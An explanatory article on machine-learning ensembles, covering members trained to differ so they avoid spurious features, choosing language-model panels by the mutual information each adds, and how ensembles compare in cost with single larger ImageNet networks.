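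| Members trained to differ, keeping the better one | 82.4% |

So the labels helped only when the members had learned different features. The method was less successful on the CelebA photographs. When engineers could use group labels to tune the methods, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. Without those labels, the competing method reached only 40.6%. The method also needs unlabelled data in which one feature appears without the other. For the skin-cancer classifier, that would mean pictures of cancers without surgical ink, or of harmless moles with it.

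### Choosing language models by the information they add

An engineer who uses existing language models can't change how they learned but can choose which ones to combine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* presents a method for yes-or-no questions. Its error model gives each language model j a hidden, normally distributed score Zⱼ. The model answers wrongly when

Zⱼ < Φ⁻¹(εⱼ)

where εⱼ is its error rate. This extends the common-factor model by letting each pair of hidden scores have its own correlation, chosen to match how often both models are wrong.

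If the errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. Otherwise, a model's value depends on what the panel already contains. If errors are equally likely whether the right answer is yes or no, the information that model j adds to a panel S is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

Here, I is mutual information, Y is the right answer, X is the models' answers, and E is whether those answers are wrong. The formula adds a term for accuracy, subtracts the overlap between answers, and adds back the excess subtracted when errors are correlated.

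Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the two answers are equally common. The second model provides 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer. Subtracting the 0.37 bits it shares with the first model, then adding back the 0.15 bits they share given the correct answer, leaves a gain of about 0.06 bits. Without the added 0.15 bits, the second model would score −0.09, below the 0 scored by a coin toss. A rule that penalises all overlap can therefore prefer a poor model to a good one.

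The method has four steps:

1. Put questions with known answers to every available model.
2. Start the panel with the model whose answers give the most information about the right ones.
3. Add the model that contributes the most further information, and repeat until the panel is large enough.
4. On a new question, look up the panel's combination of answers and choose whichever answer was more often right for that combination.

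On medical questions, a panel of five chosen from 12 models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs, so the panel used five times as many model calls to lower the error rate by roughly half a percentage point. A version without the correction chose a small Llama model, which was only 66.0% accurate, as its second member.

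On general-knowledge questions, a panel of six models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. Using all 13 models raised the error rate to about 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 combinations, and with only 8,000 questions with known answers, many combinations were rare or missing. The gains were also modest on film reviews, where the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90.

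### What one larger model would cost

Results on ordinary ImageNet photographs allow a rough comparison between the ensembles and single networks. The ensemble figures come from Yeo and colleagues, and the figures for the last three networks come from Rosales and colleagues. Each ensemble is eight times the size of one ResNet-50.

| System | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 26 million | 24.4% |
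| Eight ResNet-50s | 205 million | 21.5% |
| Eight ResNet-50s with different inputs | 205 million | 21.6% |
| One ResNet-152 | 60 million | 21.8% |
| One Swin tiny, a small transformer | 28 million | 18.7% |
| One ResNeXt-101 | 83 million | 17.1% |

The ordinary ensemble had more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-152 but did about as well, and the small transformer beat both. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how much computation a model needs, and the networks' training methods also differed. Still, the comparison agrees with the results for reward models, where one larger model could also match an ensemble.

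A better single network can also be more robust. On photographs with lines drawn over them, ResNet-50 was 35.0% accurate, ResNet-152 40.2% and the small transformer 55.3%.

Member quality also matters more than variety in large ensembles. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles of four from a pool of 304 networks. When average member quality was equal, mixing architectures worked slightly better than repeating one. But the best ensembles contained the strongest networks, even though those networks made very similar predictions.

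Methods differ more in the compute needed for training than in the compute needed to run the ensemble. Ten networks that differ only by seed take ten training runs, whereas Zaidi and colleagues trained 200 to 400 networks to select ten. Random search for a single good architecture took about as many, so an engineer who would have searched anyway does little extra training. The networks can be trained in parallel on separate machines. Lee and colleagues' method needs only one network but roughly doubles the compute for each training step.

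Using those extra resources may be worthwhile when the training data contain a misleading feature. A larger network trained on the same bird photographs could also rely on the background, and testing it on similar photographs would not reveal the fault.
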